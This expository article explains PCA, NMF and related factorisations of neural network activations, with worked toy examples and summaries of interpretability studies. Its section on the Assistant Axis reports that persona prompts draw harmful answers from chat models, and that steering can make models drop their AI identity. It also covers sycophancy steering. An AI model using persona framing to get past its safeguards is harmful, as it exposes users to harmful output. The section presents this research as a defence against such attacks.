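# Matrix factorisation of neural network activations (PCA, NMF and related methods) and its relation to feature visualisation

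## Activations, directions and what a matrix factorisation does

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Matrix factorisation and feature visualisation are two families of methods for working out what these activations represent. Matrix factorisation breaks a table of activations over many inputs into a few recurring patterns and the amount of each pattern in each input. Feature visualisation shows what a neuron or a pattern of neurons responds to, usually with an image optimised to make the response as strong as possible.

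Factorisation is older than feature visualisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to a small recurrent network in 1991 to follow how its internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

### From neurons to directions

The activations of a layer with p neurons on one input form a vector of p numbers, which is a point in a p-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. In a layer with three neurons, for example, the direction (2, 1, 0) is two parts neuron 1, one part neuron 2 and none of neuron 3. A single neuron is a direction along an axis, such as (1, 0, 0) for neuron 1.

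Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest way to study a layer, labelling each neuron, often fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the model's behaviour on both of the unrelated concepts.

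A made-up layer shows the difficulty in miniature. Three neurons carry two features, that is, two properties of the input. The layer represents the first feature as f1 = (2, 1, 0) and the second as f2 = (0, 1, 2), and an input with both features gets the sum of the two vectors. Four inputs cover the possible cases:

| Input contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
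| f2 alone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 outputs 1 for either f1 or f2 alone, so we can't tell them apart from that neuron, but we can from their directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them to directions instead of to individual neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). If so, a layer should yield more features than neurons, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Barez and colleagues point out that the same techniques can return interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that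 polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In the made-up layer, for example, neuron 2 is mixed even though there are three neurons for two features.

Recent work also suggests that individual neurons are more useful units of analysis than their reputation implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They analysed its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the transformer blocks that expand each vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately and project the result back down. About 200 of these neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, about as few units as are needed with learned features. They needed roughly 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of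 the MLP's output instead.

Their explanation is that the inside of an MLP has a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes matter to the computation. The residual stream, the running sum to which every block of a transformer adds its output, has no such special axes. Rotating its coordinates would leave the computation unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

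*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested MLP neurons against the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate what an MLP does to its input. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so over the wider range of their activations. The neurons also missed narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the selected neuron in almost none. Neurons are therefore a reasonable unit of analysis in some parts of a network and at their strongest activations. Directions are more general because they include neurons as a special case.

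### Building the activation matrix

The search for directions starts from the activation matrix A, which has n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per neuron. The four rows above form a 4 × 3 example.

For a language model, each row usually corresponds to one token (a word or piece of a word), because the model computes a separate activation vector at every token. A thousand texts of 500 tokens each give 500,000 rows.

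Activations from an image classifier need to be flattened before they form a matrix. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer as a cube of activations. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third is the channel, a detector that the network applies at every position. Flattening the cube turns the vector of channel values at each position into a row, so each column is a channel instead of a neuron. A layer with a 14 × 14 grid of positions and 512 channels gives 196 rows of 512 numbers per image, and the rows from further images are added underneath. Newer vision models cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token, which gives one row per token. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied one of these models, DINOv2, which produces 261 tokens per image and 768 numbers per token. Their 1.4 million images give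 about 365 million rows.

A flattened table no longer records which rows were neighbours, so the factorisation does not use position. Putting a factor's coefficients back on the grid afterwards gives a map of where in the image the factor occurs. Some methods average over positions first, which leaves a much smaller table with one row per image, but then this map can't be made. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that concepts are hard to locate in the input from image-level information alone.

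The factors also depend on the choice of inputs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorises the activations from one image at a time, and its groups of neurons are not meant to be reused on other images. Other methods use thousands of images of one class. In both cases, the factors describe only the rows in the table, so they cannot include a pattern that never occurs in those rows.

### The common problem and its constraints

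Given A, a factorisation looks for two matrices U and V whose product comes as close to it as possible:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² over U and V

The double bars stand for a simple sum here: take the difference between A and its reconstruction, square every entry and add up. V has p rows and k columns, and each column is a factor, a direction in activation space. U has n rows and k columns and holds the coefficients. The user chooses k, the rank. For one input i the approximation reads

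aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

so that the input's activation vector is a sum of factors, each in its own amount. In the made-up layer, whose features are known in advance, f1 and f2 could serve as the columns of V, with coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A factorisation has only the twelve numbers in A to go on.

Many different pairs of U and V have the same product, so each method adds a constraint to narrow the choice. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the known methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers all solve this same factorisation problem. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise says that most unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints".

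| Method | Constraint | Getting coefficients for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | find the nearest factor |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I: factors are orthogonal and have length 1 | multiply by V |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | solve a small optimisation problem |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | U = ψ(A) for a learned encoder ψ, with few non-zero entries per row | run the encoder |

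K-means sorts the inputs into k clusters and uses the cluster centres as factors. Each reconstruction is the average of the real activations in its cluster, which keeps it realistic. But each input gets exactly one factor, so a picture with both fur and wheels would need a cluster of its own.

PCA first subtracts the average row from A, then allows any mixture of factors that are at right angles to one another. No other method reaches a lower error at the same rank. NMF only adds factors together, so one factor can never cancel part of another, and the factors tend to look like parts of a whole. NMF needs a table without negative numbers. Activations from image classifiers often meet this requirement because the neurons commonly end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

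An SAE is a small neural network, usually with more factors than the layer has neurons. Only a few factors may be active at once, which keeps the problem from becoming trivial. Fel, Wang and colleagues gave theirs 32,000 factors for a space of 768 dimensions and allowed eight per token, and it still explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Many SAEs use a penalty instead of a fixed cap. Barez and colleagues explain that the number of active coefficients has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the standard training objective penalises the sum of the coefficients' sizes. The factors must then have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and stretching every factor to match, without making the coefficients any sparser.

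Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured how the constraints affect reconstruction error on a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. The relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. K-means left 95% of the coefficients at zero and NMF 44%, while PCA used every factor for every input. PCA minimises reconstruction error without the constraints on NMF and k-means, so its lower figure is no evidence that its factors are closer to whatever the network uses.

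### Read and write directions

To build an activation from its factors, we multiply each factor vⱼ by its coefficient and add the results. Used this way, vⱼ is a write direction. To estimate the coefficient, or how much of the factor an activation contains, we take the dot product of the activation with a vector called a read direction (multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products).

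The best vector for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the layer writes it. In the made-up layer, f1 has the write direction (2, 1, 0), which spans two neurons. The dot product of that vector with the f1-alone input is 5, but with the f2-alone input it is 1, even though that input contains no f1, because both features write to neuron 2. The vector (½, 0, 0) reads f1 from neuron 1 alone, and its dot products with the four inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, exactly the amounts of f1.

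Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, state the general condition: the dot product of a read direction with its own write direction must be 1, and with whatever else varies in the activations it must be 0. They also use a formula for the way back. If z is the reading on each input and a the activation vector, then

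write direction ≈ cov(a, z) / var(z)

With the readings 1, 0, 1, 0, the covariance is (0.5, 0.25, 0) and the variance is 0.25. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives (2, 1, 0), which is exactly right because f1 and f2 are uncorrelated across the four inputs. If they had tended to occur together, the estimate would have included some of f2.

The two vectors are used in different experiments. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the read direction to find where in an image a concept is present. To test whether the network's prediction depends on the concept, they push the activations along the write direction and see how the output changes.

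In PCA the two directions are the same, because the factors are orthogonal and of length 1. NMF has no fixed read direction. *ConSim* (2025) explains that one cannot invert the factor matrix and has to solve an equation for each new input. The step from activations to coefficients is non-linear in NMF and k-means, but linear in PCA. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests, as a belief rather than a result, that this non-linearity may be essential for finding good concepts.

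An SAE learns both vectors for every factor, the read direction in its encoder and the write direction in its decoder. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the write direction the "encoding" direction, which is easy to confuse with the encoder's read direction. Liu and Deng (2026) found in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the two directions can carry quite different information. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many read directions lined up with recognisable input tokens, but almost no write directions lined up with output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the write directions did.

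A factor over MLP neurons also has two directions in the residual stream, because the neurons take their input from the stream and add their output to it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) computes both directions from the model's weights. Multiplying the factor by the MLP's input weights gives the residual-stream direction that most activates its neurons, and multiplying it by the output weights gives the direction those neurons add when they fire.

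### Where feature visualisation starts

Feature visualisation takes a direction as given and searches for an input x that maximises the dot product of that direction with the layer's activations on x, whereas a factorisation takes the inputs as given and searches for directions. The direction to visualise can be a single neuron, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that its pairing of activations with visualisations works for any basis, and a set of factors is one such choice. The image that feature visualisation produces need not resemble anything in a dataset.

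## Principal component analysis: directions of greatest variance

PCA is the oldest of these factorisations and often the first that researchers try on a table of activations. It ranks directions by variance, the average squared distance of values from their mean. The first component is the direction along which the inputs' activations have the greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

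### The calculation

The first step, subtracting the average row, is called centring. In the made-up layer, the average of the four rows is (1, 1, 1), and the centred table, X, holds each input's difference from this average.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / n, which has one row and one column per neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show which neurons rise and fall together.

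| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The three variances add up to 2.5. Neuron 2 rises and falls with both others because f1 and f2 both contribute to its activation. Neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated.

The variance of the inputs along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. Where this is at its largest, v satisfies

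Cv = λv

so multiplying v by C changes its length and leaves its direction alone. Such a vector is an eigenvector of C, and λ, its eigenvalue, is the variance along it. In the example, C times (1, 1, 1) is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the eigenvalue is 1.5. C times (1, 0, −1) is the same vector again, so the eigenvalue is 1. The only direction left, (1, −2, 1), has an eigenvalue of 0, because the centred inputs all lie in the plane of the other two. Scaled to length 1, the components are (1, 1, 1)/√3, with 60% of the variance, and (1, 0, −1)/√2, with 40%.

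| Input contains | Centred activations | Coefficient on (1, 1, 1)/√3 | Coefficient on (1, 0, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| f2 alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| both | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 0 |
| neither | (−1, −1, −1) | −1.73 | 0 |

Neither principal component is the direction of f1 or f2. The coefficient on (1, 1, 1)/√3 measures how many of the two features are present. It is positive for the input with both, zero for an input with only one, and negative for the input with neither. The coefficient on (1, 0, −1)/√2 distinguishes an input with only f1 from an input with only f2.

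This happens because f1 and f2 are not at right angles (their dot product is 1), so PCA can't return both. Their sum, (2, 2, 2), and their difference, (2, 0, −2), are at right angles, and the two components point in these directions. A weighted sum of the two coefficients still gives the exact amount of f1, but a researcher who looked at the components one at a time, or made a picture of each, would never see f1 on its own.

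Software usually computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred table, X = WSVᵀ, instead of forming the covariance matrix. The columns of V are the components, S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and WS holds the coefficients. The variance of each component is its squared singular value divided by n. In the example, the squared singular values are 6 and 4.

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that keeping the k largest singular values gives the lowest squared error of any matrix of rank k, and that this error equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. In the example, PCA with k = 1 leaves an error of 4 out of a total of 10, while using either true feature, f1 or f2, as the single factor leaves 4.8, even with the best possible coefficients. With k = 2, the two components and the two true features both reconstruct the centred table perfectly, because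 they span the same plane.

The course notes of SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, derive PCA both by maximising variance and by minimising reconstruction error, and prove that the two give the same answer. Each centred row has a part along any chosen direction and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of these parts add up to the squared length of the row. This total doesn't depend on the direction chosen, so the direction that captures the most variance also gives the smallest reconstruction error.

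The user still has to choose k. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a certain share of the variance, such as 70%. The SOCR notes also cover parallel analysis, which repeats PCA on random data of the same size, made for instance by shuffling each column separately. This method keeps only the components with more variance than their random counterparts.

### What variance leaves out

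A feature adds variance only if its amount changes from input to input. Suppose that a feature occurs in a fraction q of the inputs, always in the same amount, and that the layer writes it as a vector of length L. The variance it adds is

q(1 − q)L²

which is zero when every input contains the feature. The made-up layer shows this if we keep only the two inputs that contain f1, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Their average is (2, 1.5, 1), so the centred rows are (0, −0.5, −1) and (0, 0.5, 1), and the only component is (0, 1, 2)/√5. This is the direction of f2. Centring has removed f1, the one feature that both inputs share. For the same reason, PCA on a model's answers to English questions won't return a component for English.

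PCA ranks rare features low because they add little variance. A feature present in 1% of the inputs adds about 1/25 as much variance as one with an equally long vector that is present in half of them. Its vector would have to be five times as long to add the same amount. Requests for help with a crime might make up far less than 1% of a chat dataset, so a direction that detects them could rank hundreds of places down the list, however strongly it affected the model's answers.

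PCA uses only the mean and covariance matrix of the data, so very different datasets can have identical components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with scatter plots of a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. All three have the same principal components. The components describe the oval cloud completely, but they miss the separate directions of the mixed clouds and don't show that the dinosaur is a single line.

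Barez and colleagues make two related criticisms of PCA on network activations. The first is that PCA measures variance over the whole table, although much of what researchers want to find depends on context. The second is that the components have to be orthogonal, although features often correlate or overlap, as f1 and f2 do at neuron 2. Both problems help explain why PCA has performed worse than most other methods on several benchmarks. However, PCA is fast and stable, and it has an exact solution, so there is no training run to tune.

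### Very large activations

Variance grows with the square of an activation's size, so a few very large activations can dominate the leading principal components. This is a problem in transformers, where a few dimensions of the residual stream often have much larger values than the rest, and a few tokens, typically including the first one in the text, often have much larger activation vectors than other tokens.

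A single outlier token or dimension can dominate the first component. A token whose vector is 100 times as long as usual adds 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares, so in a table of 10,000 tokens it contributes about as much as all the others combined. A dimension with 30 times the standard deviation of the others has 900 times their variance, which in a layer of 768 dimensions is more than the other 767 combined. The first component then lies almost along that dimension's axis, unless the other dimensions are almost perfectly correlated. A result such as "one component explains 60% of the variance" may therefore reflect a single token or dimension.

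One remedy for oversized tokens is to divide each row by its length before centring, which gives every token equal weight but discards how strongly the layer responded. In the made-up layer, the empty input has length zero, so it has to be removed. Removing it is enough to make (1, 0, −1)/√2 the first component, with 67% of the variance. Dividing the other three rows by their lengths raises that share to 96%. The component for how much is present, which was the largest in the original table, falls to 4%.

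Dividing each row by its length does little about an oversized dimension, which is still the largest entry in every row. To shrink that dimension, researchers can divide each column by its standard deviation, but then a barely active neuron counts as much as a highly active one. They can also drop the outlying tokens from the table, which keeps the original scale but requires a rule for which tokens to drop. Each choice can reorder the components, so readers need to know the preprocessing to interpret a claim about "the first component".

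### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce striking patterns from data with almost no structure. This happens when the rows have a natural order, such as tokens in a text, turns in a conversation or checkpoints from a training run, and neighbouring rows are similar. Each component's coefficients tend to form a wave when plotted in that order. The first component has the slowest wave, the next a faster one, and so on. The first two components often trace a smooth arc when plotted against each other.

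A ring of four positions can show where the waves come from. Suppose each position has a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the position opposite. The covariance matrix then multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 2, the single wave (1, 0, −1, 0) by 1 and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0. All three are eigenvectors, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The calculation depends only on how covariance varies with distance, not on what the positions contain.

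Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, works out the general case for physical systems that lie on a regular grid and have the same statistics everywhere. The components correspond to waves that fit the grid, and their eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the data, which measures how much of each wave the data contain. Dyer and Kording recall that applying PCA to natural images, which are smooth, also produced Fourier waves, and that this was among the oldest results in the theory of neural coding.

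Small shifts in timing have a similar effect. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* imagines a group of biological neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ. One component would describe them completely. If the recordings come from different sessions, however, each neuron's response may be shifted by a small time τᵢ, and then

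yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. The extra term adds a second component, which rises and then falls, and the next term in the expansion adds a third. In real recordings from a memory task, the second and third components of the animals' decision signal closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, so the appendix treats them as likely artefacts.

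Researchers have misread such waves before. In many species, individuals that live close together are genetically similar. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this alone creates periodic shapes on maps of the components, which can be mistaken for traces of specific migrations. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens had made this point in 2008 about well-known maps of human genetic variation. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn described the same problem in neuroscience and called the waves "phantom oscillations". A random walk in many dimensions also produces them.

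Parallel analysis doesn't protect against this, because shuffling the values within each column destroys the similarity between neighbouring rows. The waves in the real data therefore explain more variance than the components of the shuffled data, often by a wide margin. A fairer comparison is with random data that are equally smooth.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) checks for the problem in a network trained on nuclear physics. The network learned a vector for each number of protons in a nucleus, and PCA on these vectors showed periodic structure, including a split between even and odd numbers. The paper argues that noise would produce different patterns. The even–odd split is the more convincing evidence because it is the fastest possible alternation, which smoothness would put in the last component, yet it appears in the first two. A slow wave over the proton numbers would be much weaker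 evidence.

### The Assistant Axis

AI companies train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make the same model answer as a pirate or a ghost. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to study how activations differ between such characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used another language model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A second model classified each answer as playing the role fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. For every role, the researchers averaged the activations in the middle of the network over all the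 tokens of the fully played answers, and did the same separately for the partly played ones, as long as there were at least ten. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then centred these vectors and ran PCA on them.

Just 4 components explained 70% of the variance between these averages in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But averaging had already removed most of the differences between individual answers. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations.

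The first component had a clear meaning, with assistant-like roles (evaluators, reviewers and consultants) at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The researchers then placed the model's ordinary answers, given without any role, on each component, scaled so that the roles ranged from 0 to 1. On the first component, these answers were 0.03 from the assistant-like end. On each of the next nine, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

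The three models have different neurons, so their components are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role's vector aligned with a component in each model, and correlated these values between models. They repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as calm or flippant, in place of roles.

| Component | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma and either | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and either |
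|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.56 | near 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

The first role component is nearly the same in all three models, but the third differs. It seems to separate solitary roles from sociable ones in Gemma, empathetic from blunt in Qwen, and passionate from robotic in Llama, though the researchers put question marks after all three labels. When PCA is applied to traits instead, the third component agrees well across the models. How similar the models appear therefore depends on whether the analysis uses roles or traits.

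The main result has the same dependence, because PCA ran on vectors for characters that the experimenters chose, and their list defines the variation that the components describe. A list of only office jobs would have no ghosts at the far end, and its first component might separate managers from clerks. The way they built the table may also have favoured an assistant-like axis. At least 100 of the roles in each model contributed two vectors, one from answers that still identified as an AI and one from answers that didn't, which adds this contrast to the data. These pairs can't fully explain the axis, because the trait analysis had none and its first component still put the traits expected of an assistant at one end.

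Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in the base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Its first three components closely matched those of the chat version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 (1 means the same direction). The researchers take this as a sign that the axes come from the original training text. But the base model was processing answers written by the chat version, so the result shows that the two models represent those texts in much the same way, not that the base model would produce the same characters itself.

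For their experiments, the researchers replaced the first component with a simpler direction, which they named the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activation of ordinary answers − average of the fully played role vectors

This is a contrast vector, the difference between two group averages. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 in every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are similar but clearly different.

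They tested the axis by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it answers. In one test, the models played 50 assistant-like roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and answered questions such as "What is your name?" Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, prompted to act as a debugger, normally gave its real name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

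Another test used 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by assigning the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, usually because the model responded to a harmless version of the request instead of refusing. Steering the other way increased them slightly.

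The researchers then turned the axis into a safeguard. Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, whereas their method, activation capping, acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis and τ is a threshold. The formula raises the dot product of h and v to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. Capping activations in several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

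The first component did almost as well as the contrast vector in the steering tests, and it showed the same tendency for models to move away from the assistant end in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. It was less effective for capping. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector mainly because the first component isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the ordinary answers were not at either end. A contrast vector is built from the chosen difference, so unlike a principal component, it measures that difference even when it isn't the largest one in the table.

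### Language and sycophancy

Two other studies from 2026 use PCA to narrow down the possible directions and then use labels to choose among them. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, searched seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters for the direction that determines which language a model writes in. The data were last-token activations from at least 10,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Using only the last token also keeps the oversized activations of first tokens out of the data.

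Srivastav kept the first 150 components at each layer and picked the one that best separated the languages, measured as the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. The chosen component could therefore have little variance. Choosing it required knowing the language of every sentence, so PCA alone did not identify the language direction.

Steering showed that the direction affects what the model writes. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English answers towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same strength. Steering Chinese answers towards English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while the random direction left it at 86.6%. These results rule out the explanation that any large disturbance would switch the language. They are weaker evidence that this component is special,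 because a random direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions has little to do with anything the model represents. Steering with other high-variance components would be a stricter test.

The layers that worked best varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it. Strong steering in late layers often made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

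In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency of chat models to agree with a user who is wrong. They made 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. In every prompt, the user suggests an answer and the text ends by choosing option A. In one prompt of each pair, option A is the user's suggestion, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when the user expresses no opinion. Because both prompts end with the same words, the difference between their activations reflects whose answer was chosen rather than how the choice was worded.

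Chen and colleagues centred these 200 differences before running PCA. Centring subtracts the average difference between sycophantic and honest activations, which is the contrast vector that other steering methods use. The components therefore describe only how the difference varies from question to question. Chen and colleagues kept 100 components for Qwen and Llama and 150 for Gemma, choosing the number and the layer by how well the result separated sycophantic from honest examples. They used so many because earlier work had found sycophancy to be several behaviours with separate directions.

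To steer the model, Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference from each activation, then multiply the part inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β. Values of β above 1 made the models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between β and the behaviour averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that every increase in β moved the behaviour in the expected direction. The best of the four other methods reached 0.46, and steering with the contrast vector scored −0.12. Because β also scales the rest of the activation, the effect can't be attributed entirely to the subspace, although the best variant with part of the method removed or changed reached only 0.48. The formula also treats the two ends of every component alike, so it doesn't determine which way a change in β should move the behaviour. Chen and colleagues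 established the direction by experiment and make no claim about the mechanism.

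## Non-negative matrix factorisation in image and game-playing networks

NMF requires every factor and coefficient to be zero or positive, which suits the output of a ReLU layer, whereas PCA requires its factors to be at right angles. PCA also subtracts the average row from the table of activations. NMF uses the raw table because this subtraction would create negative entries. A feature that every input shares therefore stays in the table, and NMF can return it as a factor.

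### Why adding tends to give parts

If an NMF factor includes some activation on neuron 3, the reconstruction of every input that contains the factor also has activation on neuron 3, and no other factor can subtract it. The reconstruction is wrong for any of those inputs where the neuron was inactive. NMF therefore tends to produce factors made of neurons that are active together, with coefficients of zero wherever those neurons are inactive. PCA does not have this tendency, because one component can subtract what another has wrongly added.

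Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made this idea well known in 1999 with a table of 2,429 face images, each 19 × 19 pixels. With 49 factors, PCA returned distorted whole faces and k-means returned typical whole faces, while NMF returned mouths, noses and other parts in several positions and shapes. They warned that non-negativity might not be enough for harder datasets, such as images of objects seen from very different angles or with moving limbs. In a table of pixels, a leg in two positions makes two unrelated patterns. A late layer of an image classifier is more promising, because a channel that detects legs can respond wherever the leg is, and flattening puts its responses at all positions in the same column.

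### NMF on the made-up layer

NMF with k = 2 recovers f1 and f2 exactly. The four inputs all lie in the plane of f1 and f2, so two factors that reproduce the table without error must lie in that plane too. Every vector in the plane has the form

a·f1 + b·f2 = (2a, a + b, 2b)

If a is negative, the entry for neuron 1 is negative too, and if b is negative, so is the entry for neuron 3. NMF can therefore use only factors in which a and b are both non-negative, which excludes PCA's component (1, 0, −1)/√2. One of the inputs is f1 alone. Factors that all contain some f2 cannot add up to f1, so one factor must be f1. By the same argument, the other factor must be f2. The coefficients are then the exact amounts of each feature.

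NMF does not determine the length of each factor, because doubling f1 and halving its coefficients gives the same table. The solution also depends on having inputs with only one feature. If we keep just the two inputs that contain f1, the first factor is still f1, but the second could be f2, (2, 2, 2) or anything between them. PCA on the same two inputs recovered f2 but not f1.

### Finding the factors

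Real activations come without known features, so an algorithm has to search for U and V. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave two update rules that remain popular because they are so easy to program. In the notation used here, they are

U ← U × (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V × (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

where the multiplication by the fraction and the division are entry by entry. AV measures how strongly the real activations match each factor, and UVᵀV measures the same for the reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too much of a factor, the ratio is below 1 and the coefficient shrinks. A perfect reconstruction makes every ratio 1, and the updates stop.

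The rules are a form of gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step would add a small multiple of AV − UVᵀV to U, which could push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung gave each entry its own step size, U / (UVᵀV), which turns the addition into multiplication by a non-negative number. Because these steps can be large, Lee and Seung had to prove that the error never rises. They constructed a simpler function that equals the error at the current values and is at least as large everywhere else. Each update moves to the minimum of this function, so the true error can't rise.

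We can try this on the made-up layer, starting from the factors (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) with every coefficient at 1. The squared error is 46. One round, updating U and then V, reduces the error to 3.2 and changes the first factor to (1.97, 1.38, 0.85). After three rounds the first factor is (2.34, 1.37, 0.57), approaching a multiple of (2, 1, 0). The last entry keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because each update multiplies it by a positive number.

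The result depends on the starting point. An entry that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the data. If the two factors start out identical, with identical coefficients, they receive the same updates and stay identical. In the made-up layer, the search then ends with two copies of (1, 1, 1), up to length, and an error of 4. Even a sensible start guarantees only a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve, because the error is convex (bowl-shaped) in U alone and in V alone, but not in both together. For example, the solutions (f1, f2) and (f2, f1) both have an error of zero, but the point halfway between them has an error of 4.

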